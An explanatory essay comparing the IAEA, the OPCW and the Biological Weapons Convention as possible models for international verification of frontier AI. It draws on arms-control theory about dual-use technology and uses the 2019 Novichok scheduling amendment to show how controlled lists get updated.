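# The IAEA, the OPCW and the Biological Weapons Convention as models for governing frontier AI

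## The three treaties and the bodies behind them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are the main international arrangements for keeping nuclear, chemical and biological technology in peaceful use. The IAEA, based in Vienna, inspects nuclear material. The OPCW, based in The Hague, verifies a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The BWC bans biological weapons, but no international body checks whether its members comply. All three deal with dual-use technology, which has civilian uses as well as military or other dangerous ones. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb, and equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon.

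Since 2023 these regimes have also come up in arguments about AI. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the creation of the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies all three regimes, along with the US–Russian START treaties and an export-control arrangement, for lessons that AI agreements might use. Those lessons depend on what the regimes actually do, which the usual labels (the IAEA as inspector, the OPCW as verifier, the BWC as a bare promise) describe poorly.

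Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its obligations. Inspection is one method of verification, and both the IAEA and the OPCW use it. The IAEA uses the term "safeguards" for its system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, which exists to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. AI companies use the word differently, for the filters and refusals in their products.

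### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear programmes give some of their uranium and other fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and distribute it for use in power, medicine and agriculture. Under the bargain that grew out of the speech, countries would get help with nuclear technology if they promised not to use that help for military purposes, and inspectors would check that they kept the promise.

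Eisenhower presented the plan as a way to share civilian technology and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Röhrlich argues that it was also meant to legitimise nuclear development despite its risks, draw public attention away from military uses of nuclear energy, and shape the emerging world order. She adds that states adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones on offer.

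The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, came into force in July 1957. In its early years, the agency inspected particular reactors or shipments that it had helped to supply, or that the buyer and seller had asked it to inspect. These safeguards did not cover the rest of a country's nuclear activity. The IAEA reports that it still applied item-specific agreements of this kind in India, Israel and Pakistan in 2024.

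A second treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), expanded the IAEA's work. It opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970, and recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards under Article III, through a comprehensive safeguards agreement that opens all of its nuclear material to inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation, but voluntarily offer selected facilities for safeguards.

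The IAEA thus became the inspector for the NPT, a treaty that it is not a party to and cannot amend. The treaty's members review it at their own conferences. The inspectors' legal right to enter a country comes from a separate agreement between that country and the agency. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. The agency had 180 members at the time, so at least eleven states were under safeguards without belonging to it. Three non-nuclear-weapon states had joined the NPT but had never brought the required agreement into force. Guinea and Somalia did so in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), leaving at most one state without an agreement in force.

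A comprehensive agreement works mainly from a state's declaration, its formal report of the materials, sites or activities that a treaty covers. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities it had declared. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement whose model text dates from 1997, which gives it more information and access to look for undeclared activity. States are free to refuse the protocol, and 47 of the 191 had yet to bring one into force in mid-2025. Each year the agency can vouch only for the material a state has declared, unless the state has a protocol in force, in which case the agency can also, in time, conclude that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. According to the European Union, the agency reached that broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was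 still evaluating 63 others.

### More than an inspectorate

The IAEA has three main organs. The General Conference meets once a year and sets the general direction. Each member sends one delegate (IAEA 2026, Statute). The Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, approves safeguards agreements and the publication of safety standards, and appoints the Director General with the Conference's consent (allAfrica, *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member*, 2026). The Secretariat is the permanent staff under the Director General, including the inspectors.

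The IAEA's budget suggests a broader role than "the UN nuclear watchdog", as news reports tend to call the agency. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the operational regular budget for 2026 at €436.1 million, of which nuclear verification takes €171.4 million, or 39 per cent. Another €47.7 million goes to nuclear power, the fuel cycle and nuclear science, €48.5 million to nuclear techniques in fields such as health and food, and €42.8 million to safety and security. Most of the remainder pays for management and administration. The agency expects another €129.1 million for a separate technical cooperation programme, which helps members use nuclear science. It puts its total resources for the year at €759 million, though €187.6 million of that is for work that still needs donors.

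The IAEA promotes nuclear technology, writes safety standards for it and inspects it. When Director General Rafael Grossi opened the General Conference in September 2026, his themes included training, technology transfer and cancer treatment (WAM, *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy*, 2026). For a country with no reactor and no wish for a bomb, these services are a large part of the reason to belong. Wasil and colleagues draw the same lesson for AI, that sharing benefits gives states an incentive to take part. The arrangement is also awkward, because the agency's success in promoting nuclear technology gives it more to inspect, while members have held its 2026 regular budget at the 2025 figure in cash terms.

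### Why biological and chemical weapons went separate ways

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and "bacteriological" methods in war. It did not ban possession, and many states reserved the right to reply in kind. When diplomats in Geneva returned to the subject in the 1960s, they at first treated chemical and biological weapons as one problem.

In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological and chemical weapons separately, and the following year it tabled a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. Its case was that armies had stocks of chemical weapons and plans for using them, and no government would give those up without proof that its rivals had done the same. That proof would require inspections across the very large civilian chemical industry. Biological weapons looked slow and hard to control, and few generals would object to giving them up, so a ban could go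 ahead before anyone had designed an inspection system.

The Soviet Union and a number of non-aligned states objected that a separate biological treaty would make chemical weapons look acceptable by comparison. They also had in mind the United States, which was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and did not want a treaty to cover them. Two decisions broke the deadlock. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons unilaterally, and in March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its objection and proposed a draft covering only biological weapons. The two countries soon agreed on a common text, which left out the procedure in Britain's earlier draft for investigating alleged use.

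The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. *Latest Information*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), records the fiftieth anniversary of its entry into force. Article IX of the convention committed the parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons.

Those negotiations took another twenty years. Iraq's gas attacks during its war with Iran in the 1980s made the matter urgent, and in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection on its own territory, which it had long refused. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It set detailed rules on inspection and created an organisation to apply them. Wasil and colleagues note that its designers modelled it on the IAEA. The two conventions differ so much partly because the weapons themselves differ, and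 partly because negotiators in 1971 chose a quick agreement over a verifiable one.

### The OPCW and the Biological Weapons Convention at work

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, "regardless of whether it is specifically listed", according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, each with its own reporting and inspection rules. Industry and inspectors use the schedules day to day to know where to look.

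All OPCW members sit in the Conference of the States Parties, the 41-member Executive Council supervises the organisation between the Conference's sessions, and the Technical Secretariat carries out the inspections. The Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, drafts the budget, the Council considers it, and the Conference adopts it. For 2026 the Conference approved €82.9 million (OPCW, 2025), including €33.2 million for verification.

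Much of the OPCW's early work was watching states destroy their arsenals. Members have declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and in 2023 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. Its main remaining task is to prevent new weapons, through routine inspections of the chemical industry under Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 2026 budget provides for 210 of these inspections. The Secretariat carried out 241 a year before the Covid-19 pandemic, according to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), and the plan for 2027 returns to that number. The Convention also has separate rules for investigating the alleged use of chemical weapons and for challenge inspections, in which any site in a state can be inspected at short notice at the request of another state party.

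The BWC has far less institutional support. Its members hold a review conference roughly every five years. The ninth, in 2022, added yearly meetings in Geneva from 2023 to 2026, each lasting three days according to UNODA. A small Implementation Support Unit inside the UN handles the paperwork and submits an annual report, which the yearly meetings consider (UNIDIR, 2026). Members also exchange yearly reports on laboratories, biodefence and outbreaks, known as confidence-building measures. They request these reports from one another, and nobody checks them.

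A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can call for consultations under Article V or lodge a complaint with the UN Security Council under Article VI, and the Council may then investigate. Russia tried both in 2022 with accusations against the United States and Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation. Separately, the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack. But all of these procedures begin after an accusation, and the Convention has no inspectors of its own who might find the evidence first.

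CBW Events (2026), a project that reports on the Geneva meetings, acknowledges that people often call the treaty weak but points to an "underlying success": over half a century, biological weapons have not become as widespread as many commentators feared. The treaty has had at least one major failure. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a large secret weapons programme, which defectors revealed. Members are still arguing over what to add to the treaty. A working group on strengthening it ended its ninth session on 21 August 2026 with only a procedural report, while its main report remained in draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

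The table below compares the three. The staff numbers and the BWC budget are approximate. The inspection counts are not quite comparable because the IAEA counts "in-field verification activities", a wider category than inspections.

| | IAEA | OPCW | BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members or parties | 182 members, counting Timor-Leste; 191 states with safeguards agreements (June 2025) | 193 | 189 (May 2025) |
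| Staff | About 2,500 | About 500 | About four, in the Implementation Support Unit |
| Yearly budget | €442.1 million regular budget, including €6 million for capital spending (2026) | €82.9 million (2026) | A few million US dollars at most |
| Inspections a year | Over 3,000 in-field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations (2024) | 210 industry inspections planned for 2026, 241 for 2027 | None |
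| Power to inspect without a fresh invitation | Yes, at declared sites under a safeguards agreement; wider access under an Additional Protocol | Yes, at declared sites; at any site if another party requests a challenge inspection | No |
| Route to the UN Security Council | The Board of Governors reports a state's non-compliance | The Executive Council or the Conference refers grave cases | Any party may complain directly |

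The IAEA's General Conference approved Timor-Leste as the 182nd member on 14 September 2026, but the country still had to deposit its formal acceptance of the Statute, according to the Chinese news report *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (华声在线, 2026). The BWC reached 189 states parties when Kiribati joined in May 2025, three months after Comoros (CBW Events, 2025).

The inspection powers in the table depend on consent, and no international inspector can enter a country that has signed nothing. The IAEA and the OPCW can send inspectors without asking each time because the state consented in advance, when it ratified. Neither body can punish a state by force. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA supplies information to the Security Council and to member states, and the Council can impose sanctions or authorise military action.

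### The AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by using computers to adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

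Developers run this arithmetic on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors and similar designs that do many multiplications at once. They install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the power and cooling to run them. Chips and data centres are physical objects that an inspector could in principle find and count. Model weights are a computer file, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

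## How the technology limits what inspectors can check

Inspectors who have found and counted a piece of equipment may still be unable to tell what its owner uses it for. Even an owner with nothing to hide about the weapon in question may have good reason to keep inspectors out, because a close look could reveal other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, bases a theory of arms control on these two difficulties. They argue that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone explains little about which agreements succeed.

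Vaynman and Volpe start from a trade-off that Vaynman described in earlier work with Andrew Coe. An agreement has to give each side enough information to catch cheating, but not so much that it exposes weaknesses an adversary could exploit. They add that two properties of the technology, distinguishability and integration, affect how hard it is to strike that balance.

### Distinguishability and integration

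Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on size and other physical signs, whether military and civilian versions share a production process, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while some disease agents with both uses are microscopic. The harder the two uses are to tell apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs, through better spying or more intrusive inspections.

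Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. The more integrated a technology is, the more secrets a country risks revealing by letting inspectors in. Suppose a treaty limited armed drones, and inspectors visited a civilian drone factory to check that it was not making them. They could also learn about weak points in other military drones, the country's capacity to build more in a war, and power systems that a commercial rival would like to copy. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn much less about the rest of a country's forces. Vaynman and Volpe grade military and civilian integration separately, and assume that governments worry about their armed forces first and their economies second.

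The two properties give four combinations:

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell military from civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Few obstacles to agreement. Long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970 | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Nuclear and chemical technology, biology before 1953 |
| Wide use | Inspections are risky, but states can often do without them. Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | The "dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970, biology since 1953 |

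### The evidence from 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on a list of every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapons platform in the modern era. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed negotiations. The list has 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some, such as drones and satellites, changed over time. For each episode, they graded the technology, then looked at what states had agreed on or failed to agree on, and why. They report strong support for the theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, and no clear result in the other five.

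That score is impressive, but they did the grading themselves, and many of the grades are judgement calls. The evidence for the dead zone is also thinner than the overall score suggests, because only five episodes fall there. Biology did get a treaty, and the data set records no serious attempt at an agreement on motor vehicles. In the other three cases, cyber weapons, drones and satellites, states considered limits and failed to agree on any.

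The most persuasive cases are technologies that moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space launches used the same boosters and sites as Soviet missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites with extensive support facilities, while missiles had moved into hardened silos. US intelligence could now tell them apart, so the Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed limits on long-range missiles. Better spy satellites also helped, but a 1971 US intelligence estimate attributed the change to differences in the rockets.

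Verifying limits on weapons in space became harder as spacecraft advanced. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit with no provision for verification, because US officials believed they could recognise such weapons with their own intelligence. In the 1970s spacecraft became able to approach and dock with satellites, which made it possible to repair or sabotage them. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites for many more tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration warned that the information disclosed through inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Worsening relations only partly explain the failures, since the first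 round had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the same two governments signed a treaty limiting missiles in June 1979.

### How much of the difference comes from the technology

Civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart because they can use the same plants and follow much the same path until the last stage. But nuclear technology is largely separate from other activities, since it has few uses, costs a great deal, and usually sits on separate sites. When West Germany negotiated over NPT inspections in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how from its civilian industry, but they raised no concern about secrets outside that industry. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

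*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, rates nuclear technology the opposite way, as separable into civilian and military uses, because inspectors can monitor enrichment levels. The two ratings are compatible if the first describes what can be observed from outside a facility and the second what can be checked inside it. Satellite images can reveal an enrichment plant but not how far it enriches its uranium, which an inspector can measure from a sample. Access therefore solves much of the nuclear detection problem, at least at the sites inspectors know about.

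Chemistry is a harder test because the Chemical Weapons Convention has routine inspections even though the technology appears to belong in the dead zone. The chemical industry supplies most of the economy, and a plant that makes pesticides or plastics can look much like one that makes weapons. Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspections were possible because armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units with narrow missions, so inspectors would learn little about other forces. Inspections still put industry's secrets at risk, so chemical companies pressed for limits on them.

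This answer is inconsistent because Vaynman and Volpe give biology since 1953 exactly the same grades as chemistry (hard to distinguish, narrow in military use, wide in civilian use) but put only biology in the dead zone. According to the introduction to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), Volpe rates biotechnology in a later chapter as highly integrated in both the military and the civilian economy. That rating would remove the inconsistency, but it changes the original grade for military use.

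Chemical and biological weapons differ physically in ways the grades don't reflect. States declared chemical stockpiles totalling tens of thousands of tonnes to the OPCW, and arsenals on that scale need factories, storage sites and destruction plants. A laboratory can regrow a biological agent from a tiny sample. Biodefence can also be hard to distinguish from weapons work, since researchers who develop a vaccine may need to handle the same organism as someone developing a weapon. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the political scientist Gregory Koblentz prefers the word "multiuse" because civilian, defensive and offensive applications all overlap.

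Even so, technology cannot explain why the rules changed while its grades stayed the same. Vaynman and Volpe give chemistry one set of grades from 1850 to 2020. In that time states went from a ban on using chemical weapons, which needed no inspections, to a ban on having them, which came with an inspectorate. The nuclear grades have not changed since 1945, yet states widened the IAEA's inspection powers in stages over the following decades. Technology also doesn't explain why five nuclear-weapon states remain exempt from compulsory inspection, since their enrichment plants work on the same physics as everyone else's.

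The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention also agreed to less verification than the technology allowed. Routine inspection of the world's biology laboratories would have been intrusive and inconclusive. But investigators of an alleged attack can go to the victims and the site without searching peaceful laboratories. Britain's draft included a procedure for such investigations, which the superpowers dropped in 1971. This is consistent with the argument of Vaynman and Volpe, who ask how technology affects agreements with all else equal and state that it does not determine the outcome.

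### Where the parts of frontier AI fall

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be the worst case for inspection. They think that military AI systems will look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose deep in the code, so checking an agreement would require access to the systems' inner workings. They also expect armed forces and companies to build AI into many other things, which will make governments fear what that access might reveal. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, uses their theory to reach the same conclusion about arms control for AI in general.

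This is a forecast, and AI was not among the 24 technologies. The data set leaves out components of weapons, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve or support weapons. Vaynman and Volpe note that most of these would count as hard to distinguish and widely used, and that no international agreement limits them. They concede that states had little to gain from such agreements anyway, so the absence of treaties proves little.

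The forecast also treats AI as a single thing. In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Alan Hickey of OpenAI graded distinguishability separately for the stages of building and using a model. The middle column below draws on his analysis, and the last column applies Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning about integration to the same parts.

| Part of frontier AI | Telling military from civilian use | What an inspection could give away |
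|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Hard, though easier than for data or algorithms | The owner's plans and the work of unrelated customers |
| Training runs | Hard: the scale may show from outside, the purpose does not | Training methods, data and model design |
| Model weights | Very hard | The whole model, if anyone copies them |
| Deployed uses | Easy for weapons hardware, moderate for software, hard for research and planning | How a force fights, or how a company runs its business |

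Chips get a slightly better grade than the other inputs because they are physical and because military equipment in the field often needs durability more than speed, so it can use older designs. That difference doesn't help inspectors identify intelligence analysis or weapons research, which can run on the same chips as a commercial chatbot. Hickey suggests that satellites and sensors might detect a large training run from its power use and heat. The most revealing evidence of purpose comes from fine-tuning, when a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. An inspector could learn a good deal from finding a data set of missile photographs. But fine-tuning takes little computing power compared with the original training, so it is much easier to hide.

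Hickey concludes that limits on weapons platforms are more practical than limits on models. Inspectors can examine a missile's range and launcher, but they would struggle to confirm which model a weapon runs, since its operators can change the software after the inspectors leave.

How much these limits matter depends on what an agreement forbids. *The Tragedy of Productivity* calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because they are the same technology. If a rule applied to every training run above a certain size, inspectors would need to know how much computing went into the model but not what it was for, a task closer to weighing uranium. Governments would have to accept that such a rule would also restrict valuable civilian work. The disclosure problem would remain, since inspectors would still be inside a building that held commercial and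 possibly military secrets.

Size is only a stand-in for danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. No comparable method can show in advance what harm an AI system might cause. Researchers are trying to infer how a model works from its weights, but their results are not yet conclusive enough for the whole field to accept.

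### Intangible software, concentrated hardware

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" tend to argue that software is harder to control than nuclear material. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), published by the London think tank Chatham House, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argue that nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect from minute traces, while AI is intangible and general-purpose, which makes it difficult, if not impossible, to contain. An essay in AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), adds that AI has no "excludable" input that suppliers can withhold from everyone else, as they can plutonium or enriched uranium.

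Advanced chips are usually suggested as the closest thing in AI to the nuclear material that inspectors track. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (2025), Miles Brundage considers computing supply chains much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Brundage contrasts these two firms with the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. This compares suppliers of one technology with owners of the other, but his main point still holds, because the sales records of a few companies would give inspectors a good first list of where new chips went.

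The AI Frontiers essay accepts that the supply chain is concentrated today, but argues that Chinese companies may eventually catch up, that smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and that better algorithms get more out of each chip. These are strong arguments against using chips to deny AI to other countries, but weaker ones against inspection. A country under IAEA safeguards may own enriched uranium as long as inspectors can account for it, and an AI agreement could treat chips the same way. Smuggling undermines both denial and inspection, because inspectors can't check a chip if they don't know where it is.

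A concentrated supply chain also helps with only part of one of the two questions in Vaynman and Volpe's theory. It makes the chips easier for inspectors to find, but doesn't show what the chips are doing or make a government more willing to let inspectors in. Brundage himself expects the method to work for perhaps the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, each of which costs billions of dollars. The top hundred would be much harder to track, and the top thousand harder still. He adds that it may be very difficult to know whether a company has switched off an important safety feature, and that some dangerous changes might take only minutes.

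Open-weight models, which anyone can download, further limit what inspectors can check. By 2026 developers in both China and the United States were publishing capable ones. A government or criminal group can obtain such a model without a large training run, and no inspector can recall the copies. Companies can refuse users or block requests when a model runs on their own servers, but they lose that control over published copies. The AI Frontiers essay argues that if open models just behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips, and monitoring those chips will reveal less.

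The spread of computing power also weakens the supply-chain reply. As more sites acquire advanced chips, and as developers need fewer of them to reach a given level of ability, more of the activity that matters will take place outside Brundage's top ten. In 2026, the reply is therefore strongest for the next generation of models, whose developers still need very large numbers of new chips in one or a few places. It offers little for models already in circulation. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on behaviour, which states can check by watching the effects of what others do. They acknowledge that states would discover a violation only after the damage was done.

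## Defining what is controlled and keeping the definition current

An agreement meant to prevent harm has to name in advance something that inspectors can look for. The IAEA counts nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both define what they ban by its purpose, but only the chemical convention adds lists of chemicals. The first laws on frontier AI start from the amount of training compute, which makes them look most like the nuclear system. But the quantities the IAEA uses have stayed the same for decades, while the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling.

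### Counting nuclear material

The IAEA counts nuclear material in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer rule out someone making one explosive device. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20 per cent. At 5 per cent enrichment, roughly the level of power-station fuel, it takes about 1.5 tonnes of uranium to reach 75 kg of uranium-235.

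These figures allow for the material that a state would lose in converting and machining it. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kg of plutonium. Even so, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that the figures were far too high for a state with modern designs, and proposed cutting them to about an eighth. The IAEA kept them, and its 2022 safeguards glossary has the same values as the 2001 edition.

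To decide how often to inspect, the IAEA also estimates how long a state would take to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming it has already built and tested everything else it needs. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take 7 to 10 days, and pure compounds of either would take one to three weeks. The same material inside used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months.

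In the 2001 glossary, the IAEA set its timeliness goals roughly in line with these estimates. Inspectors should detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The agency may set longer goals for states where it has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use.

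The match is loose in the most important case, because a state with everything ready could in theory finish the metal parts well within the month. The goals are performance targets for inspectors and do not guarantee a warning, but they give the agency a standard to cite when a state keeps inspectors out. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency wrote to Iran in July 2025 that the goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that verification was therefore overdue. By November, inspectors had been without access to the material for five months.

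Counting material does not cover the other parts of a bomb, such as the design and the high explosives. A state could also take small amounts that each fall far below a significant quantity, so inspectors compare stocks and flows over a whole accounting period to check the total loss. The definition in the IAEA's Statute includes plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, but not neptunium or americium, which could also be used in a bomb and which the agency monitors under a separate scheme. Accounting also cannot find material that a state has hidden, and this gap led to the Additional Protocol.

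The IAEA's Board of Governors can add materials to the Statute's definitions, but under a comprehensive safeguards agreement an addition binds a state only once that state accepts it. This rule has done little harm in the nuclear field, where the physics of a chain reaction does not change, but in a fast-changing field it would soon produce different definitions in different countries.

### A banned purpose with lists attached

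Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines toxic chemicals by their effects, because chemists can make far too many poisons for a treaty to name them all. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor that reacts to form one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

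The condition on type and quantity makes the general purpose criterion usable, since inspectors cannot observe intentions. A company that claims to make an ingredient for pesticides can show its orders, and a stock many times larger than those orders require is evidence against its claim.

The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that work as weapons, or easily could, and have few peaceful uses. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have more commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and water-based inks. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals on a large scale. According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, these include phosgene, a gas that has killed soldiers but is also used to make plastics, and triethanolamine, a weapons precursor found in shampoo.

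A fourth class covers "discrete organic chemicals", a very broad group of carbon compounds, without listing them. Its purpose is to show inspectors which plants have equipment that could make weapons. The threshold is lower for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas.

| Class | A site must declare above | The OPCW can inspect above |
|---|---|---|
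| Schedule 1 | 100 g a year for research and medical laboratories; no exemption for work on protection | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of one compound with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

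The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the figures for Schedule 2 chemicals in Part VII, those for unscheduled chemicals in Part IX, and the exemption for small laboratories in Part VI. For Schedule 3, FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* gives the declaration threshold, and India's national authority, the NACWC, gives the inspection threshold. The negotiators anticipated some ways of evading the thresholds. A site must declare a Schedule 2 chemical if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to in the next year, so its owner cannot avoid declaring it by pausing production for a year.

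The thresholds still do not cover small-scale production of chemicals that are not on the schedules. A laboratory could make a few kilograms of a new nerve agent, enough to kill many people, and stay thousands of times below the 30-tonne threshold. The schedules also omit chlorine, because industry and waterworks use so much of it, yet it becomes a chemical weapon as soon as someone releases it to kill.

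### How Novichok reached the list

In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed, in Salisbury, England. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June killed one person. The general purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention already made the weapon illegal, but Novichoks were on none of its schedules, so their makers had no Schedule 1 duty to declare them. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, before the convention opened for signature.

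Amending the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a special conference, a majority of all parties with no vote against, and then ratification by every state that voted in favour. Article XV provides a quicker route for changing the schedules of chemicals. Any party can propose a change, which the Director-General evaluates within 60 days. The Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation, which stands if no party objects within another 90 days. If any party does object, the next Conference of the States Parties decides. An approved change normally binds every party, including those that opposed it, 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

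The United States, Canada and the Netherlands were the first to use this procedure, proposing on 16 October 2018 to add two families of Novichok-type agents. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019. Russia had meanwhile submitted its own list. According to CBW Events (2019), Russia objected on 9 April to the Council's decision on the first proposal, and Burundi objected the same day to its decision on the Russian one, so both proposals went to the Conference.

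The four governments then negotiated with help from the Secretariat, and in September Russia submitted a revised list that took account of the Director-General's criticisms. The final version, set out in the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), included further nerve agents and a group of toxic carbamates. On 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). Chemistry World reported that these were the first chemicals states had added since the convention took effect in 1997.

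The changes came into force on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack. That is fast for a treaty with 193 members, especially when members were accusing each other over the attack. To make the new entries last, the drafters wrote several of them to cover a whole family of molecules, with a fixed core and carbon side chains of any length up to a limit, so a chemist cannot avoid the controls by slightly lengthening a chain.

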